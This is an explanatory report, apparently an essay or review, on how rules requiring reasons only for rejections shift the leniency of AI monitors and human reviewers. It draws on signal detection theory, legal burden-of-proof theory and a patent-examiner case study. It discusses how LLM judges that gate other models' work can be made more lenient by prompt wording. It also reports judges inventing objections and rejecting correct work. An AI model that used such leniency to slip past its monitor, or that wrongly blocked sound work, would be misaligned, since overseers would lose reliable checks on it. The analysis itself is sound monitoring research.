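# Asymmetric justification demands and approval bias in AI monitors

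## The question, and how to measure a monitor's leniency

An AI monitor is a person or a model that approves or rejects another AI system's work, or an action that system is about to take. Suppose a company has one language model write changes to its billing software, and has a second model check each change before it goes live. The second model works from a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary English, and the prompt could end in any of four ways:

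- No reasons: "Answer APPROVE or REJECT."
- Reasons for rejection only: "Answer APPROVE or REJECT. If you reject, explain why."
- Reasons for approval only: "Answer APPROVE or REJECT. If you approve, explain why."
- Reasons for both: "Answer APPROVE or REJECT, and explain why."

An asymmetric justification demand is a rule that requires a monitor to give reasons for one verdict but not the other. Many monitors must justify only rejections, which is sensible because whoever has to fix the fault or dispute the rejection needs to know what the monitor objected to.

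The rule's effect on the verdicts is harder to determine. A monitor that must write a paragraph to reject but nothing to approve has a reason to approve. But a monitor that has to look for an objection to write down may well find one, and then reject work it would otherwise have approved. Only one experiment, on language models that review code, comes close to testing the reject-only rule directly. Most of the evidence has to come from related cases, where officials, doctors or models work under a similar rule but other conditions also differ.

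Companies let one model check another largely because generative systems produce work far faster than people can read it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance review among the uses. When the monitor is a large language model (LLM) told to grade or accept another model's output, researchers usually call it an LLM judge. Some judges evaluate outputs without blocking any. Developers run a new model on a fixed set of prompts and have a judge count how many answers pass, or how many break a safety policy. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that these counts inform decisions about release. Other monitors can block an action, like the two-stage classifier in the permission checks of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

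A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false approval is approving something flawed or dangerous, and a false rejection is rejecting something sound. Published work has several names for each. A false approval may be called a miss, a false negative or a false positive, depending on which verdict the writer counts as positive. A more lenient monitor makes more false approvals and fewer false rejections, but it is not necessarily worse at telling good work from bad. Most of the confusion about leniency comes from conflating it with this ability.

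### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates them. Statisticians and psychologists developed its modern form in the early 1950s, and it applies wherever someone must sort items into two kinds on imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection as examples.

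Every change to the billing software presents the monitor with some evidence of a fault, from almost none to overwhelming. Sound changes mostly present little and flawed changes mostly present more, though a sound change can look odd and a flawed one ordinary. The two groups can be drawn as overlapping bell curves on a single axis, with evidence of a fault increasing to the right and the curve for sound changes to the left of the curve for flawed ones. Even an excellent monitor will make mistakes where the curves overlap.

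The evidence varies by degree, but the monitor must either approve or reject each item, so it sets a cutoff on the axis, called the criterion, and rejects everything to the right of it. Two rates summarize its verdicts. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items it rejects, so the false-approval rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, also called the false-rejection rate, is the share of sound items it rejects.

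In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the peaks of the two curves are two standard deviations apart, and the line is half a standard deviation above the lower peak. About 93% of the right-hand curve and 31% of the left-hand curve then lie beyond the line. Both percentages fall as the line moves right and rise as it moves left. A monitor can catch more faults while rejecting less of the sound work only if the curves overlap less, which requires it to distinguish faulty work from sound work more accurately.

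To get back from the two rates to the picture, convert each rate to a z-score, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a given share of a bell curve. A share of 50% has a z-score of 0, one of 84% has a z-score of about 1, and one of 16% about −1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d' (read "d-prime"), measures sensitivity as the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. A monitor with a d' of 0 cannot tell flawed work from sound work. The second, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Because "reject" counts as the positive response here, a negative c means the monitor rejects on slight evidence, and a higher c means it is more lenient. For rates of 93% and 31%, the formulas give a d' of 2 and a c of −0.5, which indicates a fairly strict monitor. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the second formula,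 so it is worth checking which sign convention a published c follows.

This is a method of measurement and implies nothing about what goes on inside a model. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) applies signal detection theory to three language models answering factual questions and describes the mapping as functional, not literal.

### Why accuracy hides a shift in the criterion

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two imaginary people taking a memory test for faces, half of which they have seen before. The first correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces, but also 50% of the new ones. Both tell old faces from new about equally well, with a d' of about 2, but the second says "old" more readily, with a c of −1 compared with 0 for the first. That readiness lowers the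 second person's score to 74% correct, compared with 84% for the first.

The same thing happens with LLM judges. Chen and colleagues had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how detailed an account of its own checking came with each recommendation. In the half of the experiment where the evidence was not labeled with the restaurant it described, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with a detailed one. Sensitivity did not fall (d' went from 2.42 to 2.66), but the criterion c shifted from −0.94 to −1.59. The judges caught nearly every error in both conditions, but they rejected 39% of correct work with no account and 60% with a detailed one. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the task needed a more capable model, when the judges needed a different threshold.

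Accuracy can be misleading when faults are rare, because most items are sound and a monitor scores well by passing them. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% broke a policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the sound items; Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B is more accurate, at 0.90 to A's 0.85. The formulas above, applied to the underlying counts, give A a d' of about 1.8 and a c of 0.2, and B a d' of about 1.6 and a c of 0.6. So B is slightly less sensitive and a good deal more lenient than A, despite its higher accuracy.

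Collot and colleagues instead recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed items caught and the share of sound items cleared. This is an improvement for their aim, which is to compare how often different models misbehave, but the score still depends on the criterion. The two people in the memory test saw equal numbers of old and new faces, so their balanced accuracies are also 84% and 74%, even though their sensitivity is the same.

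The right remedy depends on whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion has changed. Treatments for failing sensitivity would not help in those cases. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe how radiologists were alarmed to discover that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different thresholds. The profession responded by having radiologists read every image once with a low threshold, then reread the suspicious ones with a high one.

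The measures have limits, some of which affect nearly every case about monitors. Calculating d' or c requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so someone must know which items were flawed. If an office publishes only its overall rejection rate, readers can't work out either one. If that overall rate falls after a new rule about giving reasons, the reviewers may have become more lenient, or the applications may have improved.

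A second limit is the assumption that both bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, d' will appear to change whenever the criterion moves, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the assumption can't be checked from yes/no verdicts alone. In Cacioli's study the curves had unequal widths in all 42 conditions. Those models were answering trivia, not reviewing work, so the finding doesn't carry over directly, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences in d' between prompts. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% also have no finite z-score, so researchers use a standard correction to move them slightly inward before calculating d'. If a monitor catches every fault, its d' therefore depends partly on the correction.

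### Where the line ought to be

How much evidence a monitor should require before rejecting depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common faults are, so a high c does not by itself show a problem.

Write q for the probability that an item is flawed, given everything the monitor has seen. Let C_FA be the cost of a false approval and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. Approving the item carries an expected cost of q × C_FA, since the approval does harm only if the item is flawed. Rejecting it carries an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FR. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

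q ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

Legal theorists derive the standard of proof in a criminal trial in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives an example in which convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the court should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 0.9. A monitor guarding billing software may face the reverse. If letting a fault through is nine times as bad as sending back a sound change, the monitor should reject any change with a probability of 0.1 or more of being faulty. It will then be right to reject many changes that are probably fine.

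The formula depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. Kaplow (2012) makes this point in *Burden of Proof* against the common argument that criminal trials need strict proof because so much is at stake. High stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and if both errors become worse by the same factor, the required standard of proof doesn't change.

The probability q combines the evidence in the item with the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are in fact flawed. The likelihood ratio separates the evidence from the base rate. It is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the item were flawed than if it were sound. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that various legal decision rules amount to a minimum for this ratio. A criterion in signal detection theory also amounts to such a minimum. With a base rate of 10%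 and the nine-to-one costs, the minimum is 1, so the monitor should reject whenever the evidence favours a fault, and its c should be 0.

If faults are rarer, so that only 1% of changes have one, the prior odds against a fault are 99 to 1, and the evidence must favour a fault by 11 to 1 before rejection is the better choice. A monitor with a d' of 2 that follows the formula perfectly will then approve about 58% of the flawed changes it sees, and no other policy would do less expected harm at that level of ability. The term approval bias is best kept for a criterion more lenient than the harm of each of the two errors and the frequency of faults warrant. Few studies report all three numbers, so the evidence usually supports only the weaker claim that one rule or prompt makes a monitor more lenient than another.

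### Burden of proof, standard of proof and the duty to give reasons

Lawyers have separate names for three things that are easy to confuse in a monitor's instructions. The burden of proof, as Linna and Linna (2025) describe it in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, determines which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact. A court needs such a rule because it must reach a decision even when the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how much evidence is enough, as a Hong Kong legal guide, CLIC's *Overview of burden of proof and standard of proof in criminal cases*, explains; it corresponds to the threshold on q. A duty to give reasons requires the decision-maker to state the grounds for a decision, and Linna and Linna tie it to the ability of the parties, the appeal courts and the public to check a judgment. "Approve unless you find a fault" places a burden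 of proof. "Reject if a fault is more likely than not" sets a standard. "If you reject, explain why" formally does neither, and a monitor could follow it exactly without changing any verdict.

### When only rejections cost something to write

In practice writing takes effort. Suppose each rejection carries an extra cost k, for the time and trouble of composing the explanation. Rejecting now costs (1 − q) × C_FR + k, approving costs what it did before, and the monitor that minimises its total cost rejects when

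q ≥ (C_FR + k) / (C_FA + C_FR)

In one example, a monitor has a d' of 2, the base rate is 10%, C_FA = 9, C_FR = 1, and k rises from 0 to 1. At k = 1, writing a rejection carries the same penalty as one false rejection.

| | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject when q is at least | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 0.41 |
| Flawed items approved | 16% | 28% |
| Sound items rejected | 16% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 90% |
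| Cost of errors per 1,000 items | 286 | 320 |

The monitor's ability is unchanged, but it lets through nearly twice as many faults. The total harm from its errors rises by 12%, even though its accuracy goes up, so a developer who chose between the two prompts on accuracy would pick the worse one. Raising the threshold to 0.5, which minimizes the total number of errors, would lift accuracy to 93%, but the monitor would then approve more than half of all flawed work.

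Whether the extra leniency is a mistake depends partly on who bears k. If k is an engineer's paid time, the company has to count it. The monitor would write 227 rejections per 1,000 items at the old threshold and 144 at the new one, and the total cost of errors and writing is lower at the new threshold (about 465 against 513). That threshold is still more lenient than the errors alone would warrant, but the company may have good reason to accept it. If k is only tedium, or a habit of brevity that a model learned in training, the company gets the additional false approvals without saving any money.

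The formula also implies that writing costs should matter most in routine, low-stakes review. If both error costs are ten times larger and k stays at 1, the threshold rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. Writing costs should also matter more for weak monitors. With a d' of 1 instead of 2, the same k doubles the share of flawed items approved, from 31% to 62%, because a monitor with poor evidence must move its line much further to reach a given probability. Once k equals the cost of a false approval, the threshold reaches 1 and the monitor approves anything it isn't certain is flawed.

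If approvals also require reasons, each taking effort m, the numerator becomes C_FR + k − m. Requiring reasons for both verdicts therefore gives the same threshold as requiring none, provided the two explanations take equal effort (k = m). They may not, because pointing to one bug takes a sentence, while explaining why a long change contains no bug could take pages. Requiring reasons only for approvals lowers the threshold. With m = 0.5 in the example, false approvals fall to about 8% and false rejections rise to 27%.

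The model leaves out an effect that works in the opposite direction. A wrong rejection does less damage when it comes with a reason, because the author can see the mistake and answer it. If the explanation halves the cost of a false rejection, that almost entirely offsets a writing cost of 0.5, and the threshold ends up at 0.105. The model also holds the base rate fixed. Kaplow's main argument in *Burden of Proof* is that legal thresholds change what people do before they reach a court, deterring some harmful acts and some harmless ones. A system that learns from its monitor's verdicts could likewise start producing more or fewer faults.

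### Four mechanisms

A reject-only rule might change verdicts in four ways, one of which is by making rejections more effort to write. This mechanism predicts more leniency, with d' unchanged and c higher. It is plausible for a tired human reviewer, but a language model doesn't get bored, and a few dozen extra words take it very little compute. For models, the mechanism therefore needs further support, such as training that rewarded short answers.

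A monitor may also drop a rejection because it cannot state a reason. Its suspicion is justified, but it can't say what is wrong, and it approves because the form requires a reason for rejecting. Lawyers have a similar concept, the production burden, which Kaplow describes as how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default. Dropped rejections also predict leniency, but unlike the effort of writing a reason, they can raise or lower sensitivity. Suppose the monitor with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 drops a fifth of its rejections, whether or not the item is really flawed. Its measured d' falls to about 1.6. If real faults are much easier to describe than imaginary ones, so that 95% of the correct rejections survive but only half of the mistaken ones, d' instead rises to about 2.2, because requiring reasons filters out mistaken rejections more often than correct ones. In both cases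 c rises to roughly 0.3.

Having to explain rejections could instead make a monitor stricter. A monitor that expects to justify a rejection may check the work more thoroughly for something to cite, and each extra check could turn up a fault that isn't there. If the chance of this is 2% per check, the monitor will reject about 10% of sound work after five checks and about 33% after twenty. The extra checks will also find real faults, so sensitivity may improve, but the criterion should shift towards strictness.

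Chen and colleagues found that even when every piece of evidence carried a label, about half of the mistaken rejections came from judges that treated an unconfirmed requirement as one the restaurant had failed. This shows that models can invent objections. But those judges had to give a reason for either verdict, so the result doesn't show whether requiring a reason only for rejections makes models do this more. The order of the answer probably matters too. A language model generates each word based on the ones before it, so an explanation can change the verdict only if it comes first.

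The remaining mechanism, unrelated to effort or searching, is that the wording of the demand may signal which verdict is expected. Psychologists use the term demand characteristics for cues in a study that tell participants what the experimenter hopes to see. Stanislaw and Todorov mention the suspicion that hypnotised people report more memories because of such cues, not because they remember better. Instructions can shift a criterion without changing sensitivity. In a 1976 analysis that Stanislaw and Todorov cite, different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they could tell the guilty from the innocent.

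A reject-only line such as "If you reject, explain why" may suggest that approval is the normal outcome and rejection needs defending, or that whoever wrote the prompt cares about rejections and wants to read some. A comparison that changes the wording but keeps the amount of writing the same would help to separate the effect of this signal from that of the effort of writing. Without such a comparison, the signal could explain a shift in c in either direction, which makes it the hardest of the four explanations to rule out.

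## Patent examiners and other US officials who must explain a refusal

Public officials worked under reject-only rules long before language models did. Several US laws require an agency, a town council or a lender to give reasons for a refusal but not for an approval. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is the most informative case. Its examiners must grant an application unless they can state what is wrong with it, and its records of more than a million decisions show how approvals change when examiners have less time to find and write up an objection.

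### Why the law puts the burden on one side

When the evidence is inconclusive, one way to decide which side should lose is to compare how bad each error would be. Kaplow says that accuracy roughly determines how many errors a legal system makes, while the burden of proof divides them between wrongful findings of liability and wrongful exonerations. He treats licences, zoning variances, mergers and drug approvals as a separate class because these decisions concern future conduct rather than past conduct. An AI monitor that clears an action in advance makes the same kind of decision. Both agencies and monitors should weigh the base rate, the evidence and how bad each error would be. For example, a drug that helps fewer than half of its patients can still deserve approval if those it helps benefit greatly and the side effects are mild.

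In this analysis the default hardly matters. Kaplow notes that the law forbids people to drive until someone approves them, but leaves them free unless someone shows grounds for committing them to an institution. A tribunal that weighs all the evidence against the right threshold would reach the same decisions under either default, except in exact ties. The default matters more when the decision-maker hasn't gathered enough evidence to weigh properly.

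Access to evidence is another reason for choosing a side, and Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, build a model around it. A plaintiff claims that some event X happened, such as a surgeon's negligence, and the defendant denies it. Both know what the evidence shows, the evidence is conclusive, and the court sees either all of it or none. If the plaintiff has the burden, she presents the evidence when it shows X and otherwise stays quiet. The defendant never presents anything, because he wins without the evidence when it favours him and it can't help him when it doesn't. If the defendant has the burden, the roles reverse. Only one party ever pays to bring evidence, so the court keeps the expected cost down by giving the plaintiff the burden when

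P(X) × plaintiff's cost of showing X < P(not X) × defendant's cost of showing not X

The probabilities reflect what the court already knows. If a surgeon left an instrument inside the patient, negligence is likely, which favours putting the burden on the surgeon.

The same inequality gives an economic argument for reject-only rules. Suppose that 30% of the applications to an office are flawed, that a reviewer needs ten hours to show a flaw, and that an applicant needs fifty to show that there is none. Putting the burden on the reviewer then takes an average of 3 hours of work per application, compared with 35 if the burden is on the applicant.

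In Hay and Spier's model, the burden of proof affects who pays to present evidence but not who wins. They assume that the cost of presenting evidence is low enough that a party will always do it when it needs to in order to win. If the party with the burden has too few hours to find the evidence, that assumption fails and the party starts to lose some cases by default.

Scholars disagree about how much weight access to evidence should carry. Stein (1995) argues that it should settle only who must produce evidence, and that efficiency favours leaving the burden of persuasion on plaintiffs even when defendants have better access. In *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, Sanchirico (2008) considers how the burden affects behaviour outside court. He finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, the contest in court influences that conduct most if the other party has the burden.

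Allen and Stein raise a more basic objection to Kaplow's proposal that courts set the required strength of evidence according to the harms and benefits of each kind of activity. In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, they argue that the cost of collecting that information is essentially infinite, and that courts do better by asking which side's story makes more sense of the evidence. They also accuse him of relying on likelihood ratios where a decision should rest on the probability given everything known, including the base rate. That charge is weak against his account of licensing, where the calculation directly includes the numbers of harmful and harmless proposals. The objection about information is more serious, at least for a court that sees each dispute once. An office that decides hundreds of thousands of similar applications a year has a better chance of estimating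 how common faults are, though it may still not know which of its approvals were mistakes.

Allen and Stein also discuss a puzzle that matters for anyone who must name a fault. In it, a plaintiff has to prove that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it, and each claim has a probability of 0.7. If the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.49, so she loses on a literal reading of "more likely than not", though most people would say she had proved her case.

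Something similar can happen in reverse when a reviewer checks work against several requirements. Suppose an application must pass four independent tests and has an 80% chance of passing each. Its chance of passing all four is only 41%, so it is probably flawed. But a reviewer who must show that it probably fails a particular test cannot reject it, because its chance of failing each one is only 20%. This leniency comes from having to identify a specific fault, so it would remain even if writing the explanation took no effort.

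### Three duties to explain a refusal

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal agencies, contains the broadest of these duties. Under 5 U.S.C. 555(e), an agency that denies a written application, petition or other request must promptly notify the person who made it and include a brief statement of the grounds. The applicant can use the statement to see what to correct or contest, and a court can review it. The agency can omit the statement if the denial affirms an earlier one or is self-explanatory, and the provision doesn't require one when the agency grants the request.

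The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. A lender that turns down an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Having to give a reason makes it harder for a lender to hide an unlawful one. It also helps applicants correct mistakes, since someone refused for a missed payment can check whether the record is right.

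Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a local government that refuses permission for a cell phone tower must do so in writing and support the denial with substantial evidence from a written record (47 U.S.C. 332(c)(7)(B)(iii)). The provision doesn't mention reasons, and in 2015 the Supreme Court decided whether it requires them. T-Mobile had applied to build a tower on residential property in Roswell, Georgia. According to Justia's *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell* (2015), council members voiced concerns at a public hearing and then voted unanimously against the tower. Two days later the city sent a letter announcing the denial and promising minutes of the hearing. It published detailed minutes 26 days after the letter.

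The Court held, six to three, that a local government must provide its reasons in writing. It argued that judges would otherwise struggle to determine, as the Act requires, whether substantial evidence supported a denial, whether the council discriminated unreasonably between providers, and whether it acted on fears about radio emissions, which the Act rules out as a ground (reproduced in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2015).

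According to SCOTUSblog's *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell* (2015), the reasons may appear in a separate document, such as minutes, if they are clear enough and reach the applicant at essentially the same time as the denial. Roswell's minutes came too late. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell, Georgia* (2015) adds that the reasons needn't be elaborate or sophisticated. Writing them therefore takes little effort. Since the council could vote first and issue its reasons afterwards, the duty could affect the vote only if members expected to have to explain it.

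These laws all require reasons for a refusal, but they differ on what should happen when the decision-maker has no good reason. Nobody presumes that a loan applicant deserves credit, so a lender may refuse on fairly thin evidence as long as it states its real reason and that reason is lawful. A town council needs substantial evidence to refuse a tower, and without it should approve. Lenders therefore have little more than a duty to give reasons, while councils also have something close to a burden of proof. Patent examiners have both, and researchers have measured what happens when examiners have less time to meet them.

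### What a patent examiner must do to reject

An application describes an invention and lists claims, which define the legal rights the applicant wants. An examiner can reject a claim without consulting earlier work, for example because the invention isn't useful or the application doesn't describe it properly. Two other grounds require a search of the prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications. To show that a claim isn't new, the examiner needs a single earlier document that covers all of it. Rejecting a claim as obvious takes the most time. The examiner usually starts from a document that covers part of the invention, finds others for the rest, and argues that a person with ordinary skill in the field would have combined them.

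The law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements when it is filed. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) write in a working paper that an examiner who fails to set out a basis for rejection must grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. In that time they must read it, search for prior art, compare the prior art with the application, write any rejection, answer the applicant's arguments and often interview the applicant's lawyer.

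Most patent applications receive at least one rejection, after which the applicant can amend the claims or argue back. Even after a "final" rejection, the applicant can appeal or start again. During the 2000s, examiners earned work credits for their first decision on an application and for its final disposal, which came when the examiner allowed it or the applicant gave up. Examiners could therefore expect more work on an application if they rejected it than if they allowed it.

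Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, predicted that under the presumption a shortage of time should make examiners err towards granting, because an examiner who runs out of time before finding grounds for refusal is supposed to allow the application. If examiners had to justify both verdicts equally, a shortage of time might instead make them err more in both directions. Frakes and Wasserman add that an allowance requires essentially no justification, so even a vague, weak rejection takes longer to write.

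### Following examiners through their promotions

The Office sets the expected hours for an application by its technical field and the examiner's grade on the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts the hours by about 10% to 15%. For applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest, an examiner gets 19.7 and 10.2 hours. An examiner who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 therefore has roughly half the time to review the same kind of application under the same legal duty.

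Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million patent applications filed from March 2001 onwards that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. They matched these to staff rosters obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They then compared each of about 9,000 examiners with herself at different grades, so that lasting differences in strictness between examiners wouldn't affect the results. They also controlled for year-to-year changes across the whole Office. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a small group of examiners in the same field, so senior examiners shouldn't be receiving better inventions.

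The changes below are in percentage points relative to the same examiner at GS-7. "Partial" marks a promotion within GS-13 that lets examiners sign some decisions alone.

| Grade | Hours per AI application | Grant rate | Grant rate, allowing for years of experience | Obviousness as a share of rejection grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
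| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 | −2.4 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 | −2.8 |
| GS-13, partial | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 | −3.5 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 | −5.0 |

Examiners grant more applications at every step. Measured against their overall grant rate of 68%, the rise at GS-14 is about 15% with the adjustment for experience and 27% without it. Wasserman's written answers for the US Senate, *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, give a slightly different range of 13% to 29%. The lower half of that range is safer to rely on, because estimates that don't adjust for years of experience may attribute some of the effect of experience to the loss of time.

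Obviousness made up 45% of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14. The other grounds did not decline in the same way. Examiners also seem to have searched less, since the share of prior-art citations that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 5.1 points, or by 2.0 after the adjustment for experience. That measure is cruder because it covers only applications that became patents, and promotion changes which applications are granted.

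### Whether the extra patents were mistakes

A rising grant rate suggests a more lenient criterion, but it doesn't show whether examiners have become better or worse at telling good applications from bad ones. Suppose that 40% of applications are flawed, and that an examiner starts by rejecting 80% of the flawed ones and 30% of the sound ones, so she grants half of all applications. Each of the other columns shows a different way her grant rate could rise to 60%.

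| | At the start | Fewer sound applications rejected | Same ability, more lenient | More faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed applications rejected | 80% | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Sound applications rejected | 30% | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Criterion c | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flawed patents as a share of those granted | 16% | 13% | 20% | 30% |

The criterion moves by a similar amount in all three cases, but the quality of the resulting patents improves in one and declines in the other two.

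To check quality, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Of these patents, 44% succeeded at both foreign offices. The rate was 7 percentage points (about 16%) lower for patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7.

A drop of 7 percentage points in the average implies that the additional patents were much weaker than the rest. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 60 of every 100 applications, and 49% of those inventions, or about 29, also succeed abroad. At GS-14 she grants 70, and 42% of them, again about 29, succeed abroad. She has granted ten more patents, and the number turned down by at least one foreign office has also risen by ten. The levels in this example are invented, but the changes match the estimates.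 The calculation assumes that grant rates rose as much for inventions with foreign applications as for others.

Frakes and Wasserman call the foreign outcomes an imperfect benchmark, and they claim only that the extra patents are of below-average quality, not that each one is invalid. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that senior examiners were mainly correcting an earlier habit of rejecting sound applications. It can't show whether they only became more lenient or also became less able to spot faults. Less searching would plausibly cause both. Nobody can calculate d' or c from these data, because the comparison covers only patents that the US office granted, with no equivalent check on the applications it refused.

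### Other explanations for the rise

Experience could also explain why examiners at higher grades grant more patents, since examiners gain years as well as grades, and an earlier study by Lemley and Sampat had found that those with more years granted more. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effects of grade and experience because examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade. Grant rates jumped at promotion and then tended to fall the longer an examiner stayed at that grade. An examiner's grant rate was about 8 percentage points higher on reaching GS-14 than on reaching GS-12, but by the ninth year at GS-14 it had dropped by more than 5 points. Obviousness rejections fell at promotion and recovered afterwards. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, and that each promotion then takes away some of the time they need to do it.

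This is good evidence that examiners don't simply become more lenient with experience, but it is strongest for the higher grades. Most examiners leave the lower grades within about a year, so there is little chance to separate the effect of a promotion from that of a year's experience. Frakes and Wasserman themselves describe separating the two as a very challenging statistical exercise in *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), a submission to the USPTO.

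Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Examiners who reach the later grades can sign decisions without a senior colleague's review, so they may grant more because nobody is checking. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in oversight. They add that careless examiners would have little reason to cut back on obviousness rejections in particular, and that supervisors would have had to relax their checks at each promotion and then slowly tighten them to produce the falls in grant rates within each grade. These are reasonable answers, but obviousness rejections take the most work, so shirking and time pressure both predict fewer of them, and the obviousness result separates the two explanations less well than it first appears to. Frakes and Wasserman also concede that supervisors may informally relax their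 checks at the lower grades, in which case the results would stand but the reason for them would change.

Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Higher pay can't easily explain the pattern, because examiners also get raises within a grade, without losing time per application, and their grant rates don't keep rising with those raises. The Office also doesn't seem to favor lenient examiners for promotion, since those who rose quickly had lower underlying grant rates than those who rose slowly. Senior examiners don't seem to receive different applications either, since the share with earlier foreign filings stayed flat across grades and the share from large organizations barely changed from GS-11 upwards.

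### Time pressure and the duty to give reasons

The study makes a good case that reviewers who must justify only rejections approve more when they have less time. It doesn't test the effect of the rule itself, because examiners at every grade had to justify rejections and could allow an application without explanation, so there was no comparison group under a different rule.

Two findings fit the idea that the rule matters. The errors leaned towards granting, as one would expect from the presumption, and the decline was concentrated in the rejections that take the most work to support. But the 19 hours cover searching as well as writing, and too little time for either would give the same result. In the cost-of-writing model, k would have to include all the effort of finding a ground for rejection. An examiner who wanted to be right would still need most of that effort even if she could reject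 with a single word.

The duty to give reasons also comes with a presumption that the application is sound. If the Office dropped the written explanation and kept the presumption, examiners short of time might still grant just as often. They might start refusing whatever they hadn't finished checking if the Office instead kept the explanation and reversed the presumption. A developer can separate the two rules in an AI monitor's prompt by asking for reasons on rejection without telling the monitor to approve when in doubt.

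In answers to the Senate, Wasserman drew on later work with Frakes which suggests that examiners near a deadline often issue hasty, low-quality rejections. These early rejections are not final, and examiners have to make up for them in later rounds, so time pressure can lead to more rejections at one stage and more grants by the end. A plausible reason is that examiners get credit for the first decision whichever way it goes. Requiring examiners to state reasons does little to prevent hasty rejections if a weak reason is enough for the moment. A monitor that can send work back repeatedly might behave the same way, so counting only its first verdicts could misrepresent how lenient it is.

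### Whether more time would be worth the cost

In the Senate answers, Wasserman reports nearly identical results after adding five more years of applications. The preferred estimate was a grant rate about 19 points, or 27%, higher at GS-14 than at GS-7. Wasserman calculates from the updated data that doubling examination time would lower the Office's grant rate by about 19 points, or about 80,000 patents a year. The original study estimated that doubling the time would lower the rate by 9 to 24 points. It also estimated that giving every examiner the hours of a GS-7 would reduce the number of patents by 40,000 to 45,000 a year.

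Granting fewer patents isn't necessarily better. With a fixed budget, more hours per application mean fewer applications processed and longer waits, and courts can strike down a bad patent later if someone challenges it. Lemley argued in 2001 that extra examination might not pay for itself, since only a small fraction of patents ever reach court. The leniency that Frakes and Wasserman measured is an approval bias only if the harm from the additional bad patents exceeds the cost of preventing them. They roughly estimate that savings on litigation alone would more than cover the additional salaries needed to give examiners GS-7 hours. They don't claim that the Office has struck the wrong balance, but they suspect that it favours output because output is easier to measure than quality.

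More time might also save applicants money. Wasserman estimates that doubling examiners' time would mean 0.56 fewer rounds of review per application. At $2,500 a round and 430,000 applications a year, that would save about $602 million a year. This assumes that lawyers wouldn't charge more to answer better rejections. Their median fees stayed flat or fell after the Office added two hours to every application in 2010, which gives the assumption some support, but doubling the time would be a far larger change.

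That 2010 increase was a rare change to time allotments, which had stayed largely the same since 1976. In 2017, while the USPTO was studying examination time, Frakes and Wasserman suggested moving some hours from junior examiners to senior ones, or phasing in the cut in hours that follows each promotion, which currently takes effect within two weeks. They also urged the Office to run controlled experiments on the number of hours. The Office could similarly test the effect of requiring reasons only for rejections by having a random group of examiners also write reasons for their allowances, with enough extra time to do it.

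## Doctors asked to justify an antibiotic prescription

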